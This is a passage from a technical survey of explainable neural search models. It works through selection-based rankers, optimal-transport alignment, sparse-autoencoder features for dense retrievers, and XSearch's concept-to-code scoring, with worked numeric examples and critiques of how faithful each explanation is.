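Less noticeable cues may not show up in this way. In IDCM, both BERT and the selector favoured the first and last passages of a document. The first passage often contains a title or an introduction, but the preference for the last has no such obvious explanation. Hofstätter and colleagues suspect that the models picked up on padding, since only the first and last passages have no neighbour on one side, which leaves the seven positions for the overlap empty. A user who saw the last passage highlighted would look for the reason in its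 words, where the padding isn't visible.

An example from the fact-checking dataset FEVER shows how hard it can be to explain a low rank. The query is the false claim "Commodore is ranked above a rear admiral", and the model selects five sentences per document. In the article on rear admirals, the selector placed the sentence that directly contradicts the claim 13th, so the ranker never received it, and the article ended up at rank 23. Leonhardt and colleagues attribute the low rank to this omission. But one of the five selected sentences also contradicts the claim, saying that the German counterpart of a rear admiral is superior to the rank that other navies call commodore. The ranker therefore gave the article a low score despite receiving relevant evidence. The reason can't be determined from the selection, and the researchers acknowledge that the ranker may use only some of the sentences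 it receives.

### Aligning two texts at the lowest total cost

Select-and-Rank shows which sentences produced the score but not which part of the query each one matches. *Rationalizing Text Matching* (Swanson, Yu and Lei, 2020) selects pieces of two texts and links them in the same step. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible.

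The model divides each text into pieces, usually sentences, and encodes each piece separately. Every pair of pieces has a cost $C_{ij}$, which is low if their embeddings are similar. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its pieces. A transport plan $P$ specifies how much of the weight of piece $i$ goes to piece $j$, and the best plan has the lowest total cost:

$$\min_P\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_jP_{ij}=\frac{1}{n},\quad\sum_iP_{ij}=\frac{1}{m}$$

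Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of pieces. The two conditions require each piece in the first text to send out exactly its own weight and each piece in the second to receive exactly its own weight.

Suppose two forum posts have two sentences each, with these costs:

| | "My Wi-Fi is unreliable" | "Waking the laptop breaks it" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wi-Fi stops after the laptop sleeps" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "The Wi-Fi is also slow" | 0.2 | 0.9 |

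Each sentence has a weight of 0.5. If the plan moves an amount $p$ between the first sentences of the two posts, the conditions determine everything else. The amounts in the top row are $p$ and $0.5-p$, and those in the bottom row are $0.5-p$ and $p$. The total cost is therefore

$$0.1p+0.3(0.5-p)+0.2(0.5-p)+0.9p=0.25+0.5p$$

which is lowest when $p$ is 0. The plan links "Wi-Fi stops after the laptop sleeps" to "Waking the laptop breaks it", and "The Wi-Fi is also slow" to "My Wi-Fi is unreliable". ColBERT's rule of taking the best match would link both sentences of the first post to "My Wi-Fi is unreliable" and ignore the other sentence.

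The example also shows why such plans are sparse. The cost is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at one end of the range, where two of the four amounts are zero. For larger texts of $n$ and $m$ sentences, some best plan always has at most $n+m-1$ links. With 30 and 20 sentences, that is at most 49 of the 600 possible links.

Since 49 links are still too many to read, Swanson and colleagues add dummy pieces that can match anything at zero cost. These absorb the weight of unmatched sentences, and the right number of them leaves exactly k links. With k set to 1 in the example, only the lowest-cost pair would remain, with a cost of 0.1. That pair is not linked in the two-link plan, so a larger k can replace links as well as add them.

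To train the encoder, the model approximates the best plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they have the required sums. Each step is differentiable, so the training signal can reach the encoder. In the ranking tasks, the plan's total cost is the score, and lower is better. Users can check the example's total of 0.25 by adding the contributions of the two links, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2.

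### Fewer links at similar accuracy

Swanson and colleagues tested the method on finding similar posts in technical forums (StackExchange) and news articles about the same event (MultiNews). They compared it with models that align sentences by attention. The MRR values are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the links are averages per pair of texts:

| Model | StackExchange MRR | Links | MultiNews MRR | Links |
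|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 92.5 | 23 | 97.6 | 637 |
| Sparse attention | 92.6 | 19 | 98.1 | 330 |
| Optimal transport | 91.5 | 8 | 98.1 | 48 |
| Optimal transport, exactly k links | 92.5 | 2 | 97.7 | 6 |

In these tasks, limiting the model to two or six links made the explanation much shorter and hardly reduced ranking accuracy. Both tasks compare texts of the same kind, though, and a short query could be harder to align with a long document.

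The researchers also tested whether the links were enough for a correct decision on e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed all but the active attention weights, the accuracy of ordinary attention fell from 82.1% to 76.3%. The transport model with three links reached 81.3% using its links alone.

Eight people then rated alignments from StackExchange. They found the optimal transport alignments less redundant and better overall, but the attention alignments more relevant. Swanson and colleagues explain that an attention model can repeat nearly the same safe match several times. Their optimal transport method took 1.6 times as long as attention to compare two texts and 3.3 times as long to train.

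### Matching legal cases

A lawyer comparing two cases needs to know where they agree and where they differ. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapt optimal transport to this task in *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction*. Their model, IOT-Match, classifies pairs of Chinese legal cases as matching, partially matching or not matching.

The model first sorts sentences into key circumstances, elements of the crime, points of dispute, and text irrelevant to the comparison. It then aligns the sentences of the two cases, with a lower cost for pairs of the same type. "Inverse" means that the model learns these costs from examples. Legal experts mark which sentences correspond, and training adjusts the costs until the lowest-cost alignment reproduces the experts' links.

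In one pair of cases, both defendants had forged identity cards and both had confessed, so the experts linked the sentences about these facts. Only one case involved smuggling people across a border and a dispute about whether this was a joint crime. The experts labelled the pair a partial match.

IOT-Match's classifier receives the selected sentences, both aligned and misaligned, because differences are evidence too. It also receives three reasons, each written by a different language model for one of the possible labels. IOT-Match then shows the user the reason for the label it predicts.

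Yu and colleagues tested IOT-Match on two datasets. ELAM has 5,000 pairs of criminal cases labeled by legal experts, and eCAIL has 7,500 pairs of cases about private lending. On ELAM, IOT-Match reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the best other model. On eCAIL, it reached 82.0%, compared with 73.3%. The larger gain on eCAIL is less convincing because the labels depend on how many tags two cases share, and the model learns to select the tagged sentences.

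The researchers also varied the classifier's input:

| Input | ELAM accuracy (%) | eCAIL accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected sentences and written reasons | 73.9 | 82.0 |
| Written reasons only | 71.3 | 68.5 |
| Selected sentences only | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| All sentences | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Unselected sentences only | 65.0 | 72.4 |

They conclude that the selected sentences are faithful because accuracy drops without them. The drop is about 5 points on ELAM, but on eCAIL the unselected sentences alone were almost as useful as the selected ones. The selected sentences are enough to make a prediction, but much of the same information also appears elsewhere in the cases.

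The written reasons enter the prediction, so they are part of a built-in explanation, and on ELAM they were more useful than the selected sentences. But Yu and colleagues trained a language model for each label to reproduce human-written explanations, and each model produces reasons for its label whatever the facts. A written reason may contain claims that appear in neither case, unlike a selected sentence, which a lawyer can check against the case file.

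### What can still reach the scorer

In Select-and-Rank and IDCM, the final scorer never processes unselected text, so rewriting that text would not change the document's score as long as the selection stayed the same. Highlights computed after the ranking do not guarantee this.

The guarantee depends on selecting the text before encoding it. In their e-SNLI model, Swanson and colleagues encode each whole sentence before selecting individual tokens. Each token's embedding also reflects the surrounding words, so masking the unselected tokens afterwards doesn't fully remove their influence.

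Unselected text can also influence the score through the selection itself. Adding a sentence that the selector scores highly can displace another, and Lyu (2025) warns in *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval* that the selector's choice can leak information about unselected parts to the scorer.

Even without such leaks, a selection can omit the decisive detail. Suppose a selector drops the line `if key not in base:` from snippet A, leaving it essentially the same as snippet B. The ranker should then give both about the same score. The explanation would correctly show what the ranker received, but users would have to open the full snippet to see that A doesn't overwrite existing keys.

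### From selected text to concepts

Selected text shows where the evidence is but not how the model interprets it. CLARITY, which Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) present in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, represents this interpretation as concept values. It selects continuous spans, typically about a fifth of the text, converts them into values between 0 and 1, and predicts a label from these values. Users can set a concept to 0 or 1 and see how the prediction changes.

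CLARITY classifies texts by topic or sentiment and does not rank documents. With BERT as its encoder, the extra stages changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points compared with ordinary BERT on each of four datasets.

However, CLARITY's guarantee is weaker than Select-and-Rank's. The encoder processes the full text before CLARITY selects the spans, and an optional connection lets the classifier use the encoder's output directly, bypassing the concepts. Predictions from the selected text alone agreed with those from the full text in 92% to 94% of cases for topics and 85% to 88% for sentiment.

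The concepts can also be hard to interpret because CLARITY learns them during training, without meaningful names. On restaurant reviews, they were about equally active for food, service, ambience and noise. "Concept_12" had a value of 0.87 to 0.88 throughout, and Bailleux and colleagues suggest that it captures general sentiment. Users can see that this value entered the prediction without knowing what it stands for.

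## Breaking embeddings into sparse concepts

CLARITY learns its concepts together with its classifier, but researchers can also extract concepts from a dense retriever that is already trained. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an embedding with a few active features out of many and then reconstructs the embedding from them. The features can serve as a post-hoc explanation of the retriever's score, or a new search model can compute its score from them. Comparing the two uses shows what changes when the same explanation becomes part of the score.

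### How a sparse autoencoder works

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than its embeddings have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that spans many dimensions. These directions overlap, but they interfere little when each text involves only a few of the concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a much longer list of activations $z$, one for each feature. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the embedding. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, give the standard training loss:

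$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second part is the sum of the activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it penalises the network for using more features than it needs.

Suppose an embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could rebuild the embedding perfectly with activations of 0.6 and 0.8 for the first two features, or with an activation of 1 for the third. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 for the first solution and 0.10 for the second, so the loss is lower with the single feature. An activation of 0.95 lowers the loss further, to 0.0975, with 0.0025 from the error and 0.095 from the penalty. Training with the penalty therefore leaves a small reconstruction error.

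Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. This removes the incentive to shrink the activations, but some error remains because a few features can't express everything in an embedding.

### Giving the features names

Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained autoencoders in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* on the embeddings of 8.8 million passages and 0.5 million queries from MS MARCO. The embeddings came from SimLM, a dense retriever that represents each text as 768 numbers. Each autoencoder had 24,576 features and was limited to an average of 32, 48, 64 or 128 active features per text. Training one took about six hours on a single consumer graphics card.

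The features have no names at first. To name each one, Park and colleagues collected the 30 passages that activated it most strongly and had the language model GPT-4.1 mini summarise what the passages had in common in at most eight words. One feature was named "Uterine anatomy and health significance".

To check whether the features were coherent, the researchers gave the same language model nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to pick out the intruder. It succeeded 86% of the time with 32 active features per text, compared with 46% for SimLM's original 768 positions and 10% for random guessing.

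### Explaining a dense retriever's score

To explain why SimLM scores a query and a passage as similar, Park and colleagues look at the features that are active in both. Six graduate students tested these explanations by predicting which of two passages SimLM had ranked higher for a query, given the texts and the active features of all three. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases, but the researchers don't report how well people do with the texts alone. The most convincing result is the 90% for pairs in which both passages were relevant and SimLM had retrieved both, because relevance alone isn't enough to predict the ranking there.

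The features leave out part of what SimLM uses. Park and colleagues measured how much by replacing SimLM's embeddings with the reconstructions and searching again:

| Active features per text | Variation not reconstructed | MRR@10 | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 86% |
| 48 | 16% | 0.338 | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 76% |
| Original embeddings | 0% | 0.411 | 46% |

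More active features make the reconstruction more accurate but the individual features less coherent. Even with 128 active features, the MRR is 10% lower than with the original embeddings, so the features can't fully explain SimLM's ranking. The overall document order changes much less, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

A list of shared features can miss more of the score than the reconstruction does. Suppose a query has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and a document has the embedding (0, 1), so their dot product is 0.80. The query activates only the third feature and the document only the second, both at 0.95. The dot product of the two reconstructions is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.72, so the reconstruction error accounts for only 0.08 of the score. The list of shared features would be empty, though, because the remaining 0.72 comes entirely from the overlap between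 the directions of two different features.

This may affect one of Park and colleagues' examples. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM missed a correct passage about viruses and ranked a passage about immune responses near the top. The researchers attribute the mistake to a feature about the immune system that the wrong passage shares with the query, but the listed features don't establish the cause. The correct passage also shares strong features with the query, and multiplying the listed activations of shared features gives at least 34.5 for the correct passage and 29.4 for the wrong one, which would favour the correct passage. However, the query and the wrong passage also activate two differently numbered features with the same description, "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions". If these count as a match, the wrong passage scores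 higher, at 37.2.

The display can also differ from the score on purpose. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest feature shown was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with an activation of 4.94. Park and colleagues multiply activations by a rarity weight, which reduced this feature to 0 because nearly every passage activates it. "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" rose from 0.90 to 5.80 and became the strongest. The weighted list is easier to understand, but it is misleading as an explanation of a single score because SimLM's similarity doesn't include any rarity weight. It can still help to explain the order of the results.

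### Using the features as the index

In the same paper, Park and colleagues build a second search model from the features, Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval. It treats features the way BM25 treats words:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i\in q\cap d}\mathrm{idf}(i)\,f_q(i)\,f_d(i)$$

The sum covers the features active in both texts. The rarity weight is $\mathrm{idf}(i)$. The terms $f_q$ and $f_d$ rise with the feature's activation in the query and the passage, respectively, with diminishing returns. At one of the paper's settings, an activation of 1 in the query gives an $f_q$ of 1, and an activation of 5 gives 2.33. As in BM25, $f_d$ also corrects for length, measured here by the passage's total activation.

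The shared features, with their rarity weights, now account for the entire score, so the explanation is exact. There is no reconstruction error because the model never compares the embeddings themselves. But the model no longer ranks documents as the dense retriever did. The document with the embedding (0, 1), which the dense retriever scored at 0.80, would now score 0 because it shares no feature with the query.

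To save space, the model stores only the strongest features of each passage. The small version stores up to 24 of them and the large version up to 65. The table compares both with SimLM, BM25 and SPLADE, a neural model that gives each text a set of weighted vocabulary words, including related words that don't occur in it. The search times are for an ordinary processor and exclude encoding the query:

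| Model | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | TREC 2019, nDCG@10 | TREC 2020, nDCG@10 | Index (GB) | Search (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.67 | not reported |
| SPLADE | 0.340 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 2.60 | 164 |
| Concept-Level, small | 0.343 | 0.643 | 0.593 | 0.57 | 118 |
| Concept-Level, large | 0.368 | 0.686 | 0.634 | 1.27 | 154 |
| SimLM | 0.411 | 0.714 | 0.697 | 26.0 | 924 |

The large version's index is about 20 times smaller than SimLM's, and its search is six times faster. The speed advantage depends on the hardware, since SimLM takes only 5.6 ms on a graphics card. Each query must still go through SimLM's encoder before the autoencoder can process it, which takes 3 to 4 ms on a graphics card in every version.

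The large version's MRR is 10% below SimLM's but twice BM25's. Park and colleagues tuned the scoring formula on the same MS MARCO queries, so the TREC results are a cleaner test. On TREC, the large version scores slightly above SPLADE in one year and clearly below it in the other. They also left out newer versions of SPLADE, which they acknowledge are stronger.

The features help most on queries where keyword search fails. For 988 queries, BM25 did not rank the correct passage in its top 1,000. On these, the MRR was 0.143 for the large version, 0.106 for SPLADE and 0.185 for SimLM. The large version's MRR is 23% lower than SimLM's, although Park and colleagues describe the two as on par.

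The numbers in the explanation are exact, but the feature names don't affect the score. For the query "when does the fall start", the matching features included "Solstices and equinoxes define seasonal cycles", which makes sense, and "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends", which is odd. Both contributed to the score. If a language model had misnamed one, the ranking would be the same, but the user would get a false reason for it.

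### A vocabulary for BM25

Park and colleagues' features describe a passage as a whole, so they can't show which part of it matched. Clavié and colleagues' method, Latent Terms, applies the autoencoder to every token instead. Each token activates 16 of 32,768 features. The method adds up each feature's activations across the text and takes the square root of the total. BM25 then uses the result in place of a word count. Summing discards the positions, but a system could store the token activations separately to show where each feature occurred.

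The autoencoder learns only to reconstruct token embeddings from ordinary web text, without any relevance labels. Clavié and colleagues tested the method on BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets from different fields. They compared it with each model's usual scoring, which is the similarity of single embeddings for Contriever and Nomic and late interaction for GTE-ModernColBERT:

| Base model | Usual scoring, average nDCG@10 | Latent Terms, average nDCG@10 |
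|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT without search training | not reported | 0.245 |

BM25 with ordinary words averaged 0.419. The low result for plain BERT suggests that the useful features come from training the model for search.

Contriever ranks better with the built-in explanation, while Nomic ranks about equally well with either method. The researchers tuned BM25's settings for each dataset. With default settings, the average over 14 of the datasets was 0.527, slightly below Nomic's own 0.530 on the same datasets. For GTE-ModernColBERT, replacing the sum of best matches with shared features lowers ranking quality by 4.7 points out of 100. That model's score already has visible parts, so there is less reason to make the change.

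The largest gain was on LIMIT, a benchmark of simple queries that single embeddings handle badly. Contriever's usual scoring put 2.7% of the relevant documents in the top 20, while Latent Terms put 51% there. BM25 with ordinary words reached 95%. Contriever's token embeddings evidently contain information that is lost when the model compresses a text into one embedding. A new scoring function can use that information, but a post-hoc explanation of Contriever's score should not include it, because the score doesn't use it.

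On five datasets with Nomic's features, scoring with BM25 averaged 0.582, while a plain dot product of the activations averaged 0.381. Clavié and colleagues attribute the gap to how often the features occur. Like words, a few are extremely common and most are rare, and BM25's rarity weights are designed for that pattern.

They also had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort the features into types. About a third responded to a particular word, such as "bridge". Only 10% responded to a narrow idea, such as buying, however it was worded. The rest responded to broad topics. For example, a software development feature responded to "junior developer" and "source code". Features like this help find documents on the right topic, but they wouldn't help a programmer choose between snippets A and B, which share a topic. To explain that choice, a feature would have to be active for code that overwrites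 existing keys and inactive for code that protects them.

### Clearer features from richer document views

Features can also be too vague to explain much. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Karl Marx's account of profit and a passage on surplus value. The features from a plain autoencoder matched them on "Detailed explanations of concepts" and "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks". Both descriptions fit these texts, but they would also fit many other texts on economics.

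Cai and colleagues suspect that a document's embedding contains the more specific ideas in a form that is hard to extract. For each of 11,796 documents, they had a language model write a summary, a description of the document's purpose, and a set of questions and answers. They trained three small networks to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's embedding, so the system doesn't need the language model when it explains a result. They trained the autoencoder on queries, documents and the generated texts together.

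An explanation lists the features that are active both in the query and in either the document's original embedding or at least one of the three predicted ones. In the Marx example, it listed "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". Only the first was active in the original embedding. That is the only document embedding the retriever uses to compute its score, so the other two features may have played no role in the score.

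For this reason, Cai and colleagues tested their explanations by editing the original embedding. They either removed the part along the directions of the listed features or kept only that part, then compared the result with the query again. Suppose a query has the embedding (0, 1), a document has (0.6, 0.8), and the explanation lists one feature with the direction (0, 1). The document's cosine similarity to the query is 0.8. Removing the feature's direction leaves (0.6, 0), which has a similarity of 0. Keeping only that direction leaves (0, 0.8), which has a similarity of 1.

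On all seven datasets in the study, removing the listed features lowered the similarity, and keeping only those features raised it. Both effects were larger than for a plain autoencoder with the same number of features. Features active in the document but not in the query had the opposite effect overall.

This is better evidence than readable names because it concerns the retriever's actual score. However, the method selects features that are active in the query, which makes the test easier to pass. The directions of these features tend to point towards the query, so removing them from any document should tend to lower the similarity. A useful control would be to remove features that are active in the query but not in the document. The comparison with the plain autoencoder is also slightly uneven, because the autoencoder used all its shared features while Xetrieval used only its strongest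 ones.

The result doesn't show sufficiency either, because the evidence alone gives a higher score than the full embedding. The edit also removes whatever made the document less similar to the query. The test covers the listed features as a group, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Each embedding can activate up to 256 features, so a full explanation could be much longer than the published examples, which list three or four.

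The predicted embeddings can also improve the ranking. When Cai and colleagues summed the query's similarities to all four versions of a document, the average nDCG@10 rose from 61.5 to 64.2 for e5-large, the main retriever in the study, and from 63.2 to 63.4 for gte-large. The explanation is still not built into the score, because each of the four similarities is as opaque as the original and the features remain a separate interpretation of them.

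### Adjustments described in words

IMRNNs change a dense retriever's embeddings for each query and describe the changes in words. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026), in *IMRNNs*, first shorten the embeddings to 256 numbers. One small network then uses the query to produce a matrix $W_q$ and a vector $b_q$, which transform every document. A second network produces a transformation from each document, and the average of these transforms the query:

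$$d'=W_q\,d+b_q\qquad q'=\bar{W}_d\,q+\bar{b}_d\qquad s(q,d)=\cos(q',d')$$

To explain the adjustment, the method subtracts the old embedding from the new one, converts the difference back to the retriever's original length, and finds the words whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. For example, if a document moves from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1), the difference is (0.3, −0.1). If the embedding of "peso" is (1, 0), its cosine with the difference is 0.95, so "peso" would be in the explanation.

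These words are a post-hoc explanation of a step that is part of the score. The model ranks the document using (0.9, 0.1) and never uses the 0.95 or the word "peso". Saxena and colleagues say that the words are not post-hoc explanations because they correspond directly to the transformation that changed the ranking, but only the transformation enters the score. The words also explain only the adjustment, not the similarity that the query and document had before it.

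For the query "What currency is used in Mexico?", the method listed the words "Mexican" and "Ridges" for the query and "Airport", "Peso" and "Mexico" for a relevant document. The adjustment lowered this document's similarity from 0.94 to 0.87, but the document rose from second place to first because other documents' similarities fell more. An irrelevant document about the weather, whose words were "Raining", "Innate" and "Sky", fell from 0.39 to 0.05. The method selects words by the size of their cosine and ignores its sign, so the embedding may have moved towards or away from a listed word. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "Ridges" and "Innate" can be spurious, since the nearest word may not match the concept behind the change. They evaluated the words only on selected examples.

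The adjustment improves retrieval, raising e5-large-v2's average nDCG on three general datasets from 0.70 to 0.74 and its nDCG on a set of financial questions from 0.20 to 0.22. These gains show that the transformation is useful, but they are not evidence that the words describe it correctly.

### How well features match human concepts

The intruder test shows that the texts behind a feature have something in common, but not that the feature is active whenever a concept is present. Measuring that requires data in which people have marked the concepts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured this in image models, using bird photos labeled for 312 attributes and photos of everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of objects.

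For each attribute, they looked for the feature, or combination of up to three features, that was active in the images with that label and inactive in the others. Combinations matched better than single features, so a human concept is often spread over several features. All the autoencoders did much worse than a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings and labels, so the embeddings contained information about the attributes that the features didn't isolate.

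Klotz and colleagues also edited images to change one attribute at a time, such as a bird's breast pattern from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Autoencoders with more features often matched the labels better, but their features responded less reliably to the edits. In one case, features that matched "orange upperparts" were also active for birds with orange underparts, and in another, features for "sports ball" were active for tennis scenes with no visible ball. Similarly, a search feature named "overwriting keys" could be active for any code that handles existing keys.

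These results come from images, and the numbers may not carry over to text, but there are signs of similar problems in language models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared which features are active before and after controlled changes to a text's meaning, and found that changes in the set of active features do not match changes in the concepts people see in the text.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Many concepts, such as temperature or colour, vary continuously, and language models represent them along curves or surfaces instead of single directions. Autoencoders tend to split such a concept among many features that each cover part of the range, and some of these features overlap. The reconstruction can still be accurate, so a low error doesn't show that the features are coherent. Looking at one feature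 at a time can therefore suggest a meaning that the feature doesn't have.

In search, "mild" in a query and "18 degrees" in a document might therefore activate neighbouring features instead of the same one. A model that counts only shared features would then miss the connection, although a dense retriever could still give the pair a high score. None of the retrieval studies compared features with concepts that people had marked in the queries and documents. XSearch instead starts with concepts that people have defined and learns from labelled matches.

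## Scoring by matching each query concept to a part of the document

XSearch computes its score by finding the concepts in a query and matching each one to a line of code. Liu and colleagues define a concept as an action or an entity together with its modifiers. The dictionary query contains two concepts, "merge two dictionaries" and "overwrite existing keys". The modifiers matter because "overwrite" alone would also fit code that overwrites a file.

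### Labels from a language model

The model learns from examples in which concepts and their matches are marked. Its training data, CodeSearchNet, has over 900,000 pairs of a description and a function in six programming languages, but it doesn't link particular words to particular lines of code. Liu and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o, a language model, to label these links in three steps, and checked its output automatically. The labels mark which tokens belong to a concept and which span of code matches each concept in the query. GPT-4o also wrote a plain-language description of each code span.

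People who checked the labels agreed with 88.3% of them. That is probably good enough to learn from, but longer queries are more likely to contain an error. If the rate applied to each link and errors were independent, only about 69% of three-concept queries would have all their links correct. GPT-4o also decides where one concept ends and the next begins, so XSearch learns the human definition as GPT-4o applies it. XSearch does not need GPT-4o when it searches.

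### Learning to mark concept tokens

XSearch builds on GraphCodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter transformer for code. The transformer computes an embedding for each token, and a small extra layer converts it into a probability $p_i$ that the token belongs to a concept. Queries and code have separate layers, and the code layer also uses each token's grammatical type.

Most tokens belong to no concept, so a model could reduce an ordinary training loss mainly by becoming more certain about easy cases. XSearch uses focal loss instead, which gives easy tokens much less weight. A token adds

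$$-\alpha(1-p_i)^{\gamma}\log p_i \quad\text{or}\quad -(1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\gamma}\log(1-p_i)$$

to the loss. The first expression applies if the token belongs to a concept, and the second if it doesn't. XSearch sets $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 2. Suppose two tokens both belong to concepts, and the model gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Under the ordinary loss, the second token would count about 11 times as much as the first. Under focal loss it counts about 560 times as much.

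### Learning to match concepts to code

A second loss trains the embeddings themselves. XSearch represents each labelled concept, and each labelled code span, by the average of its token embeddings. Training then pulls a concept towards its matching span and pushes it away from other spans. If $u$ is the cosine similarity to the correct span and $v_b$ the similarity to wrong span $b$, the loss for one concept is

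$$-\log\frac{e^{u/\tau}}{e^{u/\tau}+\sum_b e^{v_b/\tau}}$$

with a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1. Suppose the correct span has a similarity of 0.8 and the only wrong one has 0.6. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the wrong span also had a similarity of 0.8, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

The wrong spans come from parts of the same function that match other concepts, and from other functions in the same training batch. XSearch uses the 50 hardest for each concept. It selects them by taking the similarity between the concept and the span under the current model, minus the similarity a general text model computes between the concept and GPT-4o's description of the span. A high result means the current model scores the concept and span as similar even though the concept and the description differ in meaning.

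Suppose the current model gives "overwrite existing keys" a similarity of 0.80 to two spans from other functions. One span deletes existing keys, and the text model gives its description a similarity of 0.40. The other is `settings.update(new)`, and its description, "replaces the values of existing settings", gets 0.75. The differences are 0.40 and 0.05, so the first span ranks higher as a negative example for training. This is sensible, since the second span does overwrite existing keys and counts as wrong only because it belongs to a different pair.

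The total loss adds the matching loss to the two marking losses, one for queries and one for code, with equal weights.

### From a query to a score

To process a new query, XSearch keeps the tokens with a concept probability above 0.4 and groups them by similarity. It merges groups whose average embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and each remaining group counts as one concept. Liu and colleagues chose both thresholds in a small experiment on the Python test set.

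These groups are not necessarily phrases. Two requirements with similar wording, such as "sort the keys" and "sort the values", could end up in one group. XSearch would then check them as a single requirement and show only one in its explanation.

For code, XSearch works line by line. It drops lines in which no token has a concept probability above 0.4, and represents each remaining line by the average of all its token embeddings. The score for a query with $K$ concepts is

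$$s(q,d)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{1\le j\le L}\cos(\mathbf{q}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ is the embedding of concept $i$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ that of line $j$, and $L$ the number of remaining lines. For snippet B, the similarities could be:

| | `for key, value in extra.items():` | `base[key] = value` |
|---|---|---|
| merge two dictionaries | **0.9** | 0.6 |
| overwrite existing keys | 0.2 | **0.8** |

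The score is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, and the explanation is the two links in bold. The formula has the same form as ColBERT's sum of best matches, with concepts and lines in place of tokens. Dividing by $K$ doesn't change the order of results for a query, but it keeps queries from scoring higher just because they have more concepts.

The line embeddings don't depend on the query, so a system could store them in advance. Scoring a 20-line function against three concepts would then require only 60 comparisons, but the index would need up to 20 embeddings for the function instead of one.

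Search also differs slightly from training, where the labelled spans are sets of tokens that can extend over several lines. At search time, a single line has to provide the whole match, so a requirement that code fulfils only through several lines together may get a low score.

### A snippet can miss a requirement and still win

The formula averages the match scores, so code can score highly without addressing all of a query's concepts, although Liu and colleagues state that it must address them all. For a query with three concepts, a snippet that matches them at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25 averages 0.717 and ranks above one that matches each at 0.70, even though the first snippet almost certainly lacks the third concept.

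A missing requirement also lowers the average score less in longer queries, so users who specify the most requirements are the least protected against a document that misses one. If one concept scores 0.3 and the rest score 0.9, the average is 0.60 with two concepts, 0.70 with three and 0.80 with six.

The statement does hold for scores near the top of the scale. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so if the average over $K$ concepts is $s$, every match is at least $1-K(1-s)$. With three concepts, a score of 0.9 guarantees that every match is at least 0.7, but a score of 0.717 guarantees only 0.15. With six concepts, a score of 0.9 guarantees only 0.4.

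The explanation still helps here because the user can see the 0.25 next to the third requirement and reject the snippet, which a single score of 0.717 would not allow. But users have to look at the links, and a program that automatically takes the top result would miss the problem.

### Averaging or taking the minimum

Scoring a snippet by its weakest match would solve this example, with 0.25 for the first snippet and 0.70 for the second. But the minimum ignores everything except one match. Suppose two other snippets each meet all three requirements, one with matches of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.58 and the other with 0.60 each. The minimum prefers the second because of a difference of 0.02, which could easily be noise. The table compares four rules on both pairs:

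| Rule | 0.95, 0.95, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **0.72** | 0.70 | **0.79** | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.25 | **0.70** | 0.58 | **0.60** |
| Product | 0.23 | **0.34** | **0.47** | 0.22 |
| Power mean, exponent −2 | 0.41 | **0.70** | **0.74** | 0.60 |

The power mean raises each match score to the power −2, averages the results, and raises the average to the power −1/2, so low scores count more but don't determine the result alone. The power mean and the product both rank the better snippet first in each pair. The product is also easy to explain, because its logarithm is a sum with one term per requirement.

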